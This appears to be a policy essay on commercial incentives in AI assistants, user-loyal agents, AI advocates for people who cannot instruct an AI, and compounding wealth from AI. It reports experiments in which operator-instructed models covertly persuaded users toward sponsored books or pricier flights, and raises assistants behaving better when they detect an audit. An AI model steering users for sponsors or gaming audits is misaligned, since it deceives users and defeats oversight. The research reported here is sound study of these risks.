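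Other companies have made different choices. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended advertising to its search engine's AI summaries on desktop computers in May 2025. Perplexity, an AI search company, said on its help page that advertisers can't pay to appear among its product listings, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of advertising. As of May 2026, no company had publicly described an auction in which advertisers could bid for a place in the text of an answer.

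### Experiments with sponsored products

Most evidence on what an assistant could do for sponsors comes from experiments that break the rules OpenAI has set for itself. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent eBook readers to choose a book from a real Kindle catalogue. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to one of five leading models. Because sponsorship was random, sponsored books were no better on average than the rest, and people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

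| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, placed near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placed first and described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

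The last column shows what share of the books participants named as promoted were actually sponsored, averaged across participants, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Most people noticed no bias, including among those who used the openly persuasive chatbot, where only 22.3% reported any. Those who did were usually right about which books it had favoured.

The share of participants who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the model was told to persuade them. Moving sponsored books to the front of the chat made no significant difference compared with the search page. The five models did not differ significantly, so participants couldn't have protected themselves by picking a different one. With the labels, the share fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which could be due to chance, although the results are also compatible with a real drop of up to about 12 percentage points.

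It is less clear that the participants were worse off, since a book someone persuades you to read may be as good as one you find yourself. When Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 in place of their book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups and about 1 point in the search group. People who used the chatbot also enjoyed shopping more.

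The harm would be greater if sponsored products cost more. *Just Ask for a Table* describes a test by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The tenant would lose far more if her assistant did this with a $300 flight than if it steered her to a slightly less interesting novel.

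*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiments with twelve models and added four requests that an ordinary user could make to avoid the sponsor's product. The most effective one cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The paper recommends asking for a comparison table. This is an easy protection for a user who suspects a bias, but most of Salvi and colleagues' participants didn't suspect one.

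The two experiments show that a provider could steer its users with a few lines of instructions and that its customers probably wouldn't complain. They don't show that any provider currently steers its users. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but this is weak evidence of loyalty to users, since people who don't notice steering have no reason to lose trust.

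### The case for user-controlled agents

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that company promises are too fragile to rely on. They distinguish a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer should, from a go-between, who deals with both sides as a matchmaker does. Online platforms such as Amazon are go-betweens that also serve their own interests and set the terms on which buyers and sellers can meet. Kapoor and colleagues expect *platform agents*, which these companies control, to do the same.

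Platform agents could have more power over users than today's websites do. A shopper who distrusts Amazon's rankings can look elsewhere, or find a seller on Amazon and buy from it directly. If an agent does all her searching, she gradually loses the habit and knowledge she would need to check its work. The agent also learns enough about her to influence her individually, whereas advertisers now rely mostly on statistical guesses about millions of people.

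The alternative is an *AI representative*, an AI agent that acts for a principal who can instruct and dismiss it. Kapoor and colleagues call their version an "agent advocate". It would run on the user's device or in an encrypted private cloud and would have no competing obligations to a platform. It could collect offers from many shops, block attempts to track its user, and negotiate with a seller's agent without a platform in between.

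Kapoor and colleagues don't expect this to happen without help, because platforms already have the users, the data and the money to buy up competitors. They want publicly funded models and computing power, and rules that stop platforms from blocking users' agents. They also want credentials that identify who is responsible for an agent, and clearinghouses that check transactions for fraud and collusion. A user could then instruct her agent to deal only with agents of similar capability. That might work for a shopper with many sellers to choose from, but the tenant's landlord could refuse.

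The proposal has difficulties that Kapoor and colleagues largely acknowledge. Platform agents may be more convenient, and hundreds of millions of people already use platforms' chatbots despite having alternatives. A small company that starts out loyal to its users has the same reasons as a large one to stop being loyal. Earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI agent will serve its user faithfully. Kapoor and colleagues reply that users gain from any movement towards agents they control, even if no agent is perfectly loyal. This seems right unless the more loyal agent is so much weaker that its user gets worse deals.

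### Amazon and Perplexity

An agent can't do much for a shopper if shops refuse to deal with it. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of entering customers' accounts covertly, creating security risks and ignoring requests to stop. Perplexity replied that Amazon really objected because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, according to The Indian Express's *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

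In March 2026, a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's agent, Comet, from Amazon after finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken a law against computer hacking. The Ninth Circuit appeals court reversed the ban in August. It reasoned that the user was the one accessing Amazon's computers, because Comet acts on Amazon only when a user directs it to. Perplexity therefore probably hadn't broken the law. This was the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may enter online platforms. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its decision in place in September.

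The ruling lifted the ban without settling the lawsuit, which returns to the federal court in San Francisco. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon could ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. Companies can also keep agents out with technical barriers and terms of service that forbid automated access.

Even people who want agents to shop freely have some reason to share Amazon's concern in its complaint, which alleges that Perplexity disguised Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Pattison and colleagues argue that agents should identify their purpose and the person who authorised them, and that platforms should disclose how they treat agents. But agents that identify themselves are easier to block, so requiring them to do so would hurt users unless the law also limited blocking.

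A victory for Perplexity would help people use agents that Amazon doesn't control, but it wouldn't make those agents loyal to their users. Perplexity also has investors and might one day want a commission on what Comet's users buy.

### A legal duty of loyalty

A *fiduciary* is someone whom the law requires to put another person's interests first, such as a lawyer acting for a client. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that some online companies should have similar duties. He argued that people depend on these companies, reveal a great deal to them and can't check what they do, much as patients do with doctors. The companies could still make money from users' data, but they couldn't invite people's trust and then betray it. An assistant that remembers details of a user's family, health and finances fits Balkin's description better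 than most of the websites he had in mind.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to giving online companies fiduciary duties to their users. Directors of an American company typically owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. Facebook, their main example, earned nearly all its money from advertising that depended on collecting data and holding people's attention. Its directors would have to serve both the shareholders who gained from this and the users who were harmed by it. Khan and Pozen argued that a duty weak enough to leave the business alone would achieve little, and could do harm by making the company look trustworthy and distracting lawmakers from stronger measures such as breaking it up.

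Balkin replied that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a law requiring loyalty to users would limit what shareholders could demand. This is convincing as a matter of law, since many investment firms have shareholders and still owe fiduciary duties to their clients. OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must weigh other interests against those of shareholders, but this only allows them to favour users and does not require it. Balkin's reply is a weaker answer to Khan and Pozen's economic point, because a company that earns $18 whenever the tenant buys B has a reason to interpret its duty as narrowly as possible.

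What the duty requires therefore matters more than whether it is called "fiduciary". Fiduciary law often lets a client consent to a conflict of interest after the adviser discloses it. In the eBook experiment, more than half of participants chose a sponsored book despite a warning and clear labels, so a duty that providers could satisfy with labels might change very little.

A ban on commissions would be stronger. Since the end of 2012, Britain has banned financial advisers from taking commission on new investment advice to ordinary customers. Advisers began charging fees instead, which many people with small savings were unwilling or unable to pay. A similar ban for AI assistants could make free ones worse or scarcer, and some users would reasonably prefer an assistant that sometimes favours a sponsor to no assistant.

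### Paying, open-weight models and audits

ChatGPT users can avoid ads by paying $20 a month, but relatively few do. ChatGPT had over 100 million paying subscribers and more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December, according to Sostav (2026), a Russian marketing news site. So about 8% of users paid, and a smaller share had no ads, because subscribers to the Go plan still see them. People who can't afford a strong assistant are therefore the most likely to use an assistant that advertisers pay for.

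Charging users a subscription doesn't remove the provider's incentive to steer them toward sponsored products either. In the eBook experiment, persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored product by 34.4 percentage points compared with placing it first. If persuasion had the same effect for products that pay an $18 commission, it would earn the provider an extra $6.19 per purchase on average (0.344 × $18). Three purchases a month would bring in nearly as much as the subscription. The provider could collect both the subscription and the commissions, unless it had promised not to and someone could check that it kept the promise.

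Open-weight models let a user choose who gives the assistant its instructions. She can run the model herself or switch to another company that hosts it, so no single provider can restrict her to its partners. But the ten open models in *Just Ask for a Table* also favoured sponsors when their operator nudged them to, so openness helps only if the operator is loyal to the user. A developer could also train a model to prefer certain products, and users would struggle to detect this. Kapoor and colleagues add that many of the best open models come from platform companies, which could use their licences to forbid agents that threaten their business. For now, open models mainly benefit people with technical skills, and organisations that can run assistants for their members.

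Audits could help everyone who uses an assistant, including people who never read the results. An auditor can repeat the vacuum cleaner test thousands of times, while the tenant asks once. If sponsorship raises the chance of a recommendation from 20% to 60%, a few dozen requests, half with sponsorship and half without, would usually reveal the effect. If it raises the chance only to 25%, the auditor needs about 2,200 requests, which is still practical with software.

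However, the auditor has to know which products have sponsors, and a provider could make its assistant behave better whenever it recognised a test. Volkswagen similarly programmed cars to pollute less during emissions tests. Salvi and colleagues note that it is hard to audit an assistant without access to its objectives, constraints and logs, so a regulator would probably need the power to demand that access.

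## AI advocates for children, future people and others who cannot direct an AI

An infant has no assistant that takes instructions from him, so he can't switch to another one or rely on an auditor to test it, as a user can when she suspects that her assistant favours its provider. An agent could still act for him if other people told it what to pursue. Such an agent is an *AI advocate*, which, unlike an AI representative, serves someone who can neither instruct nor dismiss it.

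The difference matters most when the agent makes a mistake. If the tenant's own agent keeps suggesting fifth-floor flats without a lift, she tells it about the pram and it stops. Her son can't correct an advocate that misjudges what he needs, so it could repeat the mistake for years. The advocate's principal is technically whoever wrote its instructions, so the advocate can be perfectly intent-aligned and still serve the child badly.

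### Four design decisions

Somebody has to answer four questions before an advocate can start work:

1. *Who sets the mandate?* The mandate states what the advocate should pursue. An advocate told to protect a boy's health would give different advice about boxing lessons from one told to protect his freedom to choose.
2. *How does the advocate infer interests?* It might use what a person said in the past, how she behaves now, what similar people want, or a general list of human needs.
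3. *Who pays for the computing power?* If a property developer spends $10,000 on AI analysis for a planning dispute and the advocate gets $10, the advocate will probably miss arguments that the developer's agents find. A levy of 2% on the developer's AI spending would give it $200, and more whenever the developer spent more.
4. *Who can remove it?* This includes anyone who can change the underlying model, since an update could alter the advocate's judgement without anyone deciding to replace it.

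### Young children

Courts already appoint people to speak for children. Since 1974, US states that want certain federal child-protection funds have had to provide a *guardian ad litem* for each child in an abuse or neglect case. The guardian investigates and tells the court what she thinks would be best for the child, which may not be what the child asks for. Parents would normally speak for their child, but in these cases they are accused of the abuse or neglect.

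Volunteer advocates for children have a mixed record. Cynthia Osborne and colleagues, in *The Effect of CASA on Child Welfare Permanency Outcomes* (2020), compared Texas children in state care who had a volunteer advocate with similar children who didn't. Those with an advocate were less likely to return to their parents or find another permanent home. Judges may have given advocates to the children with the hardest cases, which statistical adjustment can only partly correct. The result is also hard to interpret because returning home is good for some children and dangerous for others. A study of AI advocates would have the same difficulty, since measuring whether they helped requires deciding what is in the child's interests.

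Parents are usually a child's best advocates. A mother looking for a flat, for example, has every reason to find a warm one for her son. But if an AI advocate runs on a parent's account, that parent can read its notes, change its instructions or turn it off, so it is least reliable when the parent's interests conflict with the child's. In a custody dispute, each parent could bring an "advocate for the child" that supports their own side. A court could avoid this by appointing and paying for a single advocate itself. An advocate that watched every home for signs of neglect would catch more cases but would also put millions of ordinary families under surveillance.

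A child's wishes also change as he grows, partly because of what adults choose for him. Suppose his parents are considering a strict religious school. At 25, he may be glad of whichever choice they made, so an advocate that perfectly predicted his adult opinion would have no basis for preferring either. In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg suggested keeping important options open until the child can choose for himself. By that standard, an advocate should clearly oppose publishing a boy's medical history online. The standard is less helpful for choosing a school, because every upbringing closes some options.

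English child-protection cases show how an advocate could gradually become a representative. The child typically has both a guardian and a solicitor, and the solicitor normally follows the guardian's instructions. If the child disagrees with the guardian and understands enough to give instructions, the solicitor follows the child instead. An AI advocate could similarly start following the child's instructions one subject at a time. A ten-year-old might direct it on where he spends his weekends, but not on surgery until years later.

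### People with severe cognitive impairment

The settled wishes a person had before advanced dementia may conflict with what she seems to want now. Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease, in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student who visited her thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if she had signed a document years earlier refusing life-saving treatment if she developed Alzheimer's. He thought they should respect it because it expressed her view of her life as a whole. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this would sacrifice a woman who was enjoying her life to values she might no longer hold.

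An AI advocate that knew everything about Margo's past and present selves still couldn't settle whose wishes should count. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, people who make decisions for someone else must consider both past and present wishes, but the Act doesn't rank them. Whoever writes an AI advocate's mandate would have to rank them or leave the hardest cases to a human.

AI could help more with finding out what a person used to want. David Shalowitz and colleagues combined earlier studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006) and found that relatives and other stand-ins correctly predicted patients' treatment choices 68% of the time. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) have proposed training a language model on a patient's own writing to improve such predictions. This would not help a person who has had a severe impairment since birth and has never written or said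 what she wants. Her advocate would have to rely on her behaviour and her carers' reports, and some carers have a stake in the decision. A care home, for example, may lose income if she moves out.

### Future people

People who will rent in the same city in a hundred years have no past wishes or present behaviour for an advocate to study. The philosopher Derek Parfit identified a deeper difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose the city chooses between a motorway and a railway. The choice affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a century it will have changed who exists. If the motorway leaves the air dirtier, the residents then can't complain that it made them worse off, because if the city had built the railway, other people would have been born instead. An advocate therefore can't argue that the motorway would make its clients worse off.

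The number of future people can depend on the decision too. Suppose one plan leads to a city of two million people with a welfare of 60 each, and another leads to a city of one million with a welfare of 100 each. The first has higher total welfare (120 million against 100 million), and the second has higher average welfare. An advocate for "future people" would recommend the first plan if its mandate were to maximize total welfare, and the second if its mandate were to maximize the average.

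A mandate can avoid part of this problem by protecting conditions rather than particular people. *The Role and Activity of the Deputy Commissioner for Fundamental Rights* (Krajnyák, 2023) summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss that each generation should pass on a diversity of options, a comparable quality of life and fair access to natural resources. New Zealand's environment commissioner reasoned in 2002 that future preferences are hard to determine, but that people will still need food, clean water and energy. An advocate with such a mandate could argue against polluting a reservoir without knowing who will drink from it, but would have little basis for favouring a library over a concert hall.

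In Future Design, a movement started by the Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, living people speak as future ones. In 2015, the town of Yahaba had some of its residents discuss local policy as if they lived in 2060. Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues tested a simpler version in *Negotiating with the Future* (2017). Groups of three chose between more money for themselves and an option that left more for later groups. Of the ordinary groups, 28% chose the second option, compared with 60% of groups where one member had the job of speaking for later groups.

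So a representative with no extra votes can change a group's decision, at least in a laboratory. But everyone in that experiment knew that the later groups wanted money. The result doesn't show that people who imagine themselves in 2060 are right about what residents will want then, or that a group would listen to an AI system in the same role.

### What became of offices for future generations

Three national offices have worked as advocates for future people, and governments and parliaments had more say over them than anybody they served.

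| Office | Strongest power | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's commission, created in 2001 | Asking parliamentary committees to wait while it assessed a bill | Parliament abolished it in 2007 |
| Hungary's commissioner, created in 2007 | Telling polluters to stop and taking them to court | Parliament merged the office into a general ombudsman's from 2012 |
| Wales's commissioner, created in 2015 | Reviewing public bodies and making recommendations | Still operating |

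The Israeli commissioner could delay bills so effectively that he had an informal veto. According to Krajnyák, parliament closed the commission partly because of its cost and partly because members feared it had too much authority over their work.

Hungary's office had about 40 staff by the end of 2008, according to Converge, a European sustainability project. Its first commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, helped get future generations mentioned in the country's new constitution. The same reform reduced his independent post to that of a deputy, who can only propose that the main commissioner act. Fülöp had asked the Constitutional Court to review the change, but the commissioner who absorbed his office took over the case and dropped it. Fülöp resigned in 2012, according to AJBH's *The Role of the Ombudsman*.

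The loss was smaller in practice than on paper, because the old office had rarely used its power to go to court and the deputy has kept some influence. In 2018, for example, the Constitutional Court used the deputy's arguments in ruling against a law that would have allowed unlimited drilling of groundwater wells.

Wales has the weakest of the three designs. Its commissioner must act as a "guardian" of future generations' interests and monitor 55 public bodies (Minnis, 2026, *The Well-being of Future Generations Act*). These bodies must take all reasonable steps to follow the commissioner's recommendations. The commissioner's strongest power is to formally review one or more of them, which the first commissioner did twice in seven years.

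In March 2026, the Equality and Social Justice Committee of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, concluded in *Fit for the Future?* that progress had been too slow and that few people knew about the law. Ministers appoint and fund the commissioner, who is supposed to hold them to account, and an accounting rule stops the commissioner's office from saving money for reviews. The committee wants the Senedd to appoint and fund the commissioner instead, and wants ministers to consider letting the commissioner start legal challenges. Committee member Mick Antoniw, a former minister, warned that the law could become a box-ticking exercise, the Caerphilly Observer reported.

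The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Report 2025* (2025) credits the law with ambitious transport policies and a progressive school curriculum. That may be right, but we can't observe what Wales would have done without the law. The Welsh Government's *Written Statement* endorsed 22 of the report's 23 recommendations for public bodies, though endorsing them is much easier than carrying them out.

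The two offices that could obstruct powerful people lost their independence or closed, while the one that mostly advises survived. Three cases can't establish a rule, and Hungary merged all its specialised ombudsmen at once, so this office may not have been singled out. An AI advocate would be easier to get rid of than any of these three offices. A ministry could cancel its account in an afternoon, without dismissing 40 people who might object publicly. A safer design would give the advocate a fixed term, guaranteed computing power, and a funder other than the body whose decisions it examines. A separate organisation should also have the right to go to court if somebody switches the advocate off early, so that the challenge doesn't depend on the advocate's successor.

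### Animals

An advocate can at least study how animals behave. Researchers have measured how hard a hen will push against a weighted door to reach a nest box, which shows how much she wants it compared with food. But what an animal wants is not always good for it. A dog, for example, will work hard for chocolate, which can poison it. These tests also cannot determine how much a hen's discomfort should count against a higher price for eggs.

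The Swiss canton of Zurich had a lawyer for animals in cruelty cases from 1992 until 2010. The last one, Antoine Goetschel, became widely known for losing a case on behalf of a pike that an angler had taken about ten minutes to land. In March 2010, roughly 70% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require such lawyers in every canton. Unlike children, animals will never vote, and most of the people who decide whether to keep an advocate for them eat meat. An advocate for animals therefore has the least secure position of all, even if it interprets their behaviour well.

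### Language models as stand-ins for people

The most thoroughly tested way to infer an absent person's views is to have a language model answer as that person would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and surveyed them. In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to other survey questions.

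| Basis for the prediction | Answers that matched |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details such as age, sex and politics | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With the fullest information, the model came fairly close to predicting people's answers as consistently as they repeated them. It did only about one percentage point better than giving everyone the most common answer when it had demographic details alone. Interviews did not improve predictions of what people did with real money in economic games, so the method predicts what adults say better than how they behave.

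*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a model could take a person's place in a group discussion. Small groups of people in Britain gave opinions on political questions, an AI mediator drafted a joint statement, and each participant criticised the draft before the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues trained models to write those criticisms. One participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained model produced a criticism with the same point, while the same model without this training produced one that questioned whether the country needed the tax.

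Their standard for a good stand-in doesn't require it to use the person's words. It requires the group to reach an outcome worth as much to the people involved:

representation error = difference between the value of the outcome with the person and with the stand-in.

When trained models replaced one or all of the participants, the revised statements scored about as well as the originals. However, another AI model estimated those scores, and no participants rated the results. The mediator also tended to disregard unusual criticisms, which makes the test too easy for models representing people who raise them. If the mediator would have ignored the only wheelchair user in a group, a model standing in for that person could fail to mention wheelchairs and the test would show no error. Jarrett and colleagues intend their models for simulations and don't propose that they replace human accountability.

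These results don't transfer to the people who need advocates. Park and colleagues could interview their participants, but nobody can interview a baby or someone who will be born in 2100. An advocate for either would have to rely on something closer to the demographic details, which added almost nothing. The researchers could also check each prediction against a real answer. Without real answers, nobody could tell an advocate that is right 73% of the time from one that is right 30% of the time. And even a perfect prediction of what a three-year-old would say isn't a good guide to what he needs.

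Even for adults, the field lacks good datasets and tests for simulating real individuals at scale, according to *InterviewSim* (2026). Some simulations are also designed to hide uncertainty. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) instructs its model, "Do not hedge or speak in generalities". That may produce realistic survey answers, but an advocate for future people should say when it is guessing.

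### Separate advocates or duties for every assistant

Developers could also protect people who can't direct an AI by giving ordinary assistants duties towards them. Anthropic, for example, already asks Claude in its constitution not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. The constitution also lists the safety of vulnerable groups and the interests of non-human beings whose welfare matters morally among the values for Claude to weigh.

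One stated goal of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to prevent serious harm to "users or others". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, and that a model should carefully control the side effects of its work. A child affected by that work therefore has some protection but is not among those who can give the model instructions.

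Suppose the landlord asks his AI agent for a listing that hides the lead paint in the nursery. A duty not to harm or deceive others gives the agent a reason to refuse. If he only asks for the highest rent he can get, the same duty doesn't require the agent to point out that a high rent would leave the family less to spend on their child. An advocate for the child could make that argument, look for lead in the building's records and appeal if the landlord ignored it.

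Duties built into assistants apply in millions of conversations where nobody would appoint an advocate, and they cost almost nothing to run. But the developer can rewrite them, and the people they protect rarely see when an assistant breaks them. Stronger duties would also conflict with loyalty to the user. An assistant negotiating for a tenant, for example, would serve her poorly if it gave the landlord's interests equal weight. It makes more sense to keep the duties modest and appoint separate advocates for decisions that are large, hard to reverse and likely to put a person's interests in conflict with those of whoever usually speaks for them.

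### Who gains the influence

A sceptic could object that an AI advocate gives influence to whoever writes its mandate rather than to the people it is supposed to serve. Suppose a dam would bring a town $20 million in benefits today and cause $100 million of damage in 75 years. The mandate includes a *discount rate*, the percentage by which a harm counts for less each year it is delayed. At 1%, the damage counts as $100 million ÷ 1.01⁷⁵, or about $47 million, and the advocate opposes the dam. At 5%, it counts as about $2.6 million, and the advocate supports the dam. An official who wanted the dam could choose 5% and present the advocate's support as the view of future generations.

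The objection is right about this advocate, but AI can also be used to check how much the mandate matters. An AI system can argue the case from fifty different starting points, which a human advocate could hardly do. A long analysis with GPT-6 Astra cost $3, so fifty would cost $150. If the advocate opposed the dam under every mandate that the town's parties proposed, no party would have gained much by writing the mandate. If its advice changed at a discount rate of about 2.2%, the council would know that it had to decide whether the rate should be above or below that figure, and it could no longer present its own choice as the wish of people who don't exist yet.

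This works only if opponents can propose mandates too, and if the model doesn't favour one side under every mandate. Lawfare describes the values in Claude's constitution as superseding any instruction from a user, so the developer also influences what an advocate will argue. Running the same mandates on models from several companies would reveal some of this influence, but not a bias that all the models share.

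Whoever writes an advocate's mandate also gains more if the advocate has more power. An advocate that can only demand documents and publish its reasoning is hard to abuse, but the Welsh experience suggests that public bodies can often ignore it. An advocate with a veto could protect its clients, but whoever wrote its mandate could also use their name to block anything he disliked. A reasonable compromise is to let the advocate delay a decision until officials have publicly answered its arguments. Israel's commissioner had a similar power, and parliament abolished his office after one term.

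## Whether advantages from AI compound

Most of the losses described so far happen once or repeat at about the same size. A tenant who pays $720 a year too much has lost $7,200 after ten years, and a landlord who spends the extra rent is no better placed to win the next negotiation. If he instead invests it in a better agent that wins him still more rent, he benefits from *cumulative advantage*, a process in which having more now makes further gains larger or easier.

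A relative lead can also last forever without growing. An investor who has twice his neighbour's savings and earns the same return will always have twice as much. The gap in dollars widens every year, but his share of their combined wealth stays at two-thirds. His share rises only while his wealth grows faster than his neighbour's.

### How fast a lead grows

Let one group's wealth grow at a rate g each year and everyone else's at a rate h. After t years,

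new ratio = old ratio × ((1 + g) ÷ (1 + h))ᵗ.

Suppose the people who direct capable AI own 30% of all wealth, and everyone else's 70% grows at 7% a year.

| Growth of the 30% | Years until it is half of all wealth | Years until it is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | never | never |
| 10% | about 31 | about 110 |
| 17% | about 9.5 | about 34 |

If one group's wealth grows three percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, that group takes a generation to own a majority of all wealth and more than a lifetime to own nearly all of it. Everyone else's share shrinks, but at 7% a year their wealth still grows to about eight times its original value in 31 years.

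The difference in growth rates also has to persist for the share to keep rising. If the 30% grows at 10% for only ten years and then slows to 7%, the same rate as the rest, its share stops at 36%. Ten years at 17% would take it to 51%, where it would stay, so a short burst of fast growth can still create a large and lasting lead.

### Capital that no longer needs workers

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, makes the best-known argument that AI will keep growth rates unequal. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate without limit unless governments redistribute it or a shock such as a war destroys it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right once machines can do all the work. They make no claim about when that will happen.

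The argument depends on what happens to wages as people accumulate machines. Capital becomes more plentiful relative to labour when, for example, a town doubles its machines from $1 million to $2 million while its population stays the same. Capital and labour are *gross complements* if capital's share of income then falls, and *gross substitutes* if it rises.

| | Return on machines | Income from machines | Wages | Capital's share |
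|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | $100,000 | $200,000 | 33% |
| After, if gross complements | 4% | $80,000 | $280,000 | 22% |
| After, if gross substitutes | 8% | $160,000 | $230,000 | 41% |

Extra hammers are of little use without more workers, so owners who accumulate capital of this kind drive down their own returns and drive up wages. Trammell and Patel argue that this has kept inequality from spiralling in the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. By contrast, robots that could do any job would stay useful without more workers, however many robots there were.

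Wages also help people with little wealth catch up. A worker with $50,000 in savings who earns a 7% return and adds $5,000 from her wages increases her savings by 17% that year. A millionaire who earns the same return and has no wages to add increases his by only 7%. If her labour became worthless, her savings would also grow at 7%, or more slowly if she had to live on them. Poor countries have also grown faster than rich ones on average for about 75 years, because they could import equipment that made their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to end this catch-up growth.

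Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objected that capital's rising share of income need not approach 100%. It could climb from 30% to 70% and stop, leaving wages that people can save and governments can tax. For capital to outgrow labour forever, each new machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they require. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, a new machine must earn 33% of its price each year, however many machines already exist. Rapid progress makes this harder because the improvements that let machines replace workers also make older machines obsolete.

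The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dos Capital* that Albrecht's objection misses the point, since Trammell and Patel assume that machines have already replaced labour. He is right about their final scenario, but the objection matters for the decades before it. Even in those decades, the objection doesn't rule out a growing lead, because patient owners could still buy machines from impatient ones if the total stock stopped growing.

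People might also keep paying for human work that machines could do. Alex Imas, who co-wrote *Agentic Interactions* and works at Google DeepMind, argued this in a later discussion with Trammell, hosted by Patel. A patient may want a doctor to deliver a diagnosis even if software produced it. In an experiment he described, people offered much more for an art print made by a person than for one made by AI, though the gap shrank when there were 500 copies. If people soon have all the machine-made goods they want, the prices of those goods could fall faster than their quantity rises, and wages could remain a large share of income.

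Trammell accepted that the effect on capital's share could go either way, but he expects people to keep inventing new things for machines to make. A medieval Mongolian economist who imagined only more yurts, yogurt and horses might have concluded that rich people would spend nearly all their money on singers, but people found other things to buy. Imas answered that economists lack the data to settle this, because nobody has measured how much people would pay to keep a human involved across many kinds of work. The switch from complements to substitutes is therefore a projection that hasn't yet happened across the whole economy.

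### Saving more and earning more

Trammell and Patel distinguish the high inequality that automation would create from inequality that keeps growing afterwards. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for US income before redistribution, and the highest national figure on record is 0.63. If everyone saved the same fraction, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, they think the coefficient might settle at a level such as 0.95. For inequality to keep growing, the rich would have to save a larger fraction or earn a higher return than everyone else.

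Rich people have historically saved a larger share of their income than others. In a world without wages, a fortune grows at its rate of return multiplied by the fraction of that return its owner reinvests. If everyone earns 10%, the wealth of people who reinvest all their returns grows at 10% a year, and the wealth of people who spend three-tenths of their returns grows at 7%. At those rates, if the first group starts with 30% of all wealth, it will hold half after about 31 years, even if its members are no better at investing. If automation raised returns to 30%, the same habits would produce growth of 30% and 21%, and the first group would hold half after about 12 years.

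Imas doubted that the richest people would keep saving. People usually accumulate money partly to win admiration, and wealthy industrialists have tended to buy things and build libraries. If they had enough of what capital could produce, returns would fall and they would spend more. Trammell replied that a few exceptions would be enough, because someone who wants to settle other planets or spread a religion may never feel that he has enough money, so he will save the most and eventually own the most. This reply is hard to dispute over a century but matters much less over twenty years. The process it describes also favours patient people, who aren't necessarily the people with the best AI.

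Large fortunes may also earn more per dollar. Piketty found that the biggest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the endowment's size. Bigger funds can hire better managers and reach more investment opportunities. AI could narrow this difference by making good advice cheap, but a larger budget will still buy more of it. The differences in saving and in endowment returns were observed before capable AI existed, and whether AI will widen them is uncertain.

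### Investments that small savers cannot buy

Many AI companies sold their early shares only to large investors. According to Trammell and Patel, private companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. They attribute the rise mainly to the importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. A large investor can examine a company's secret research before buying, while a small one has to guess and so offers less.

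Small savers also tend to own things that AI won't make more productive. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes. They own 1% of the public shares held by American households, while the richest 1% own 54%.

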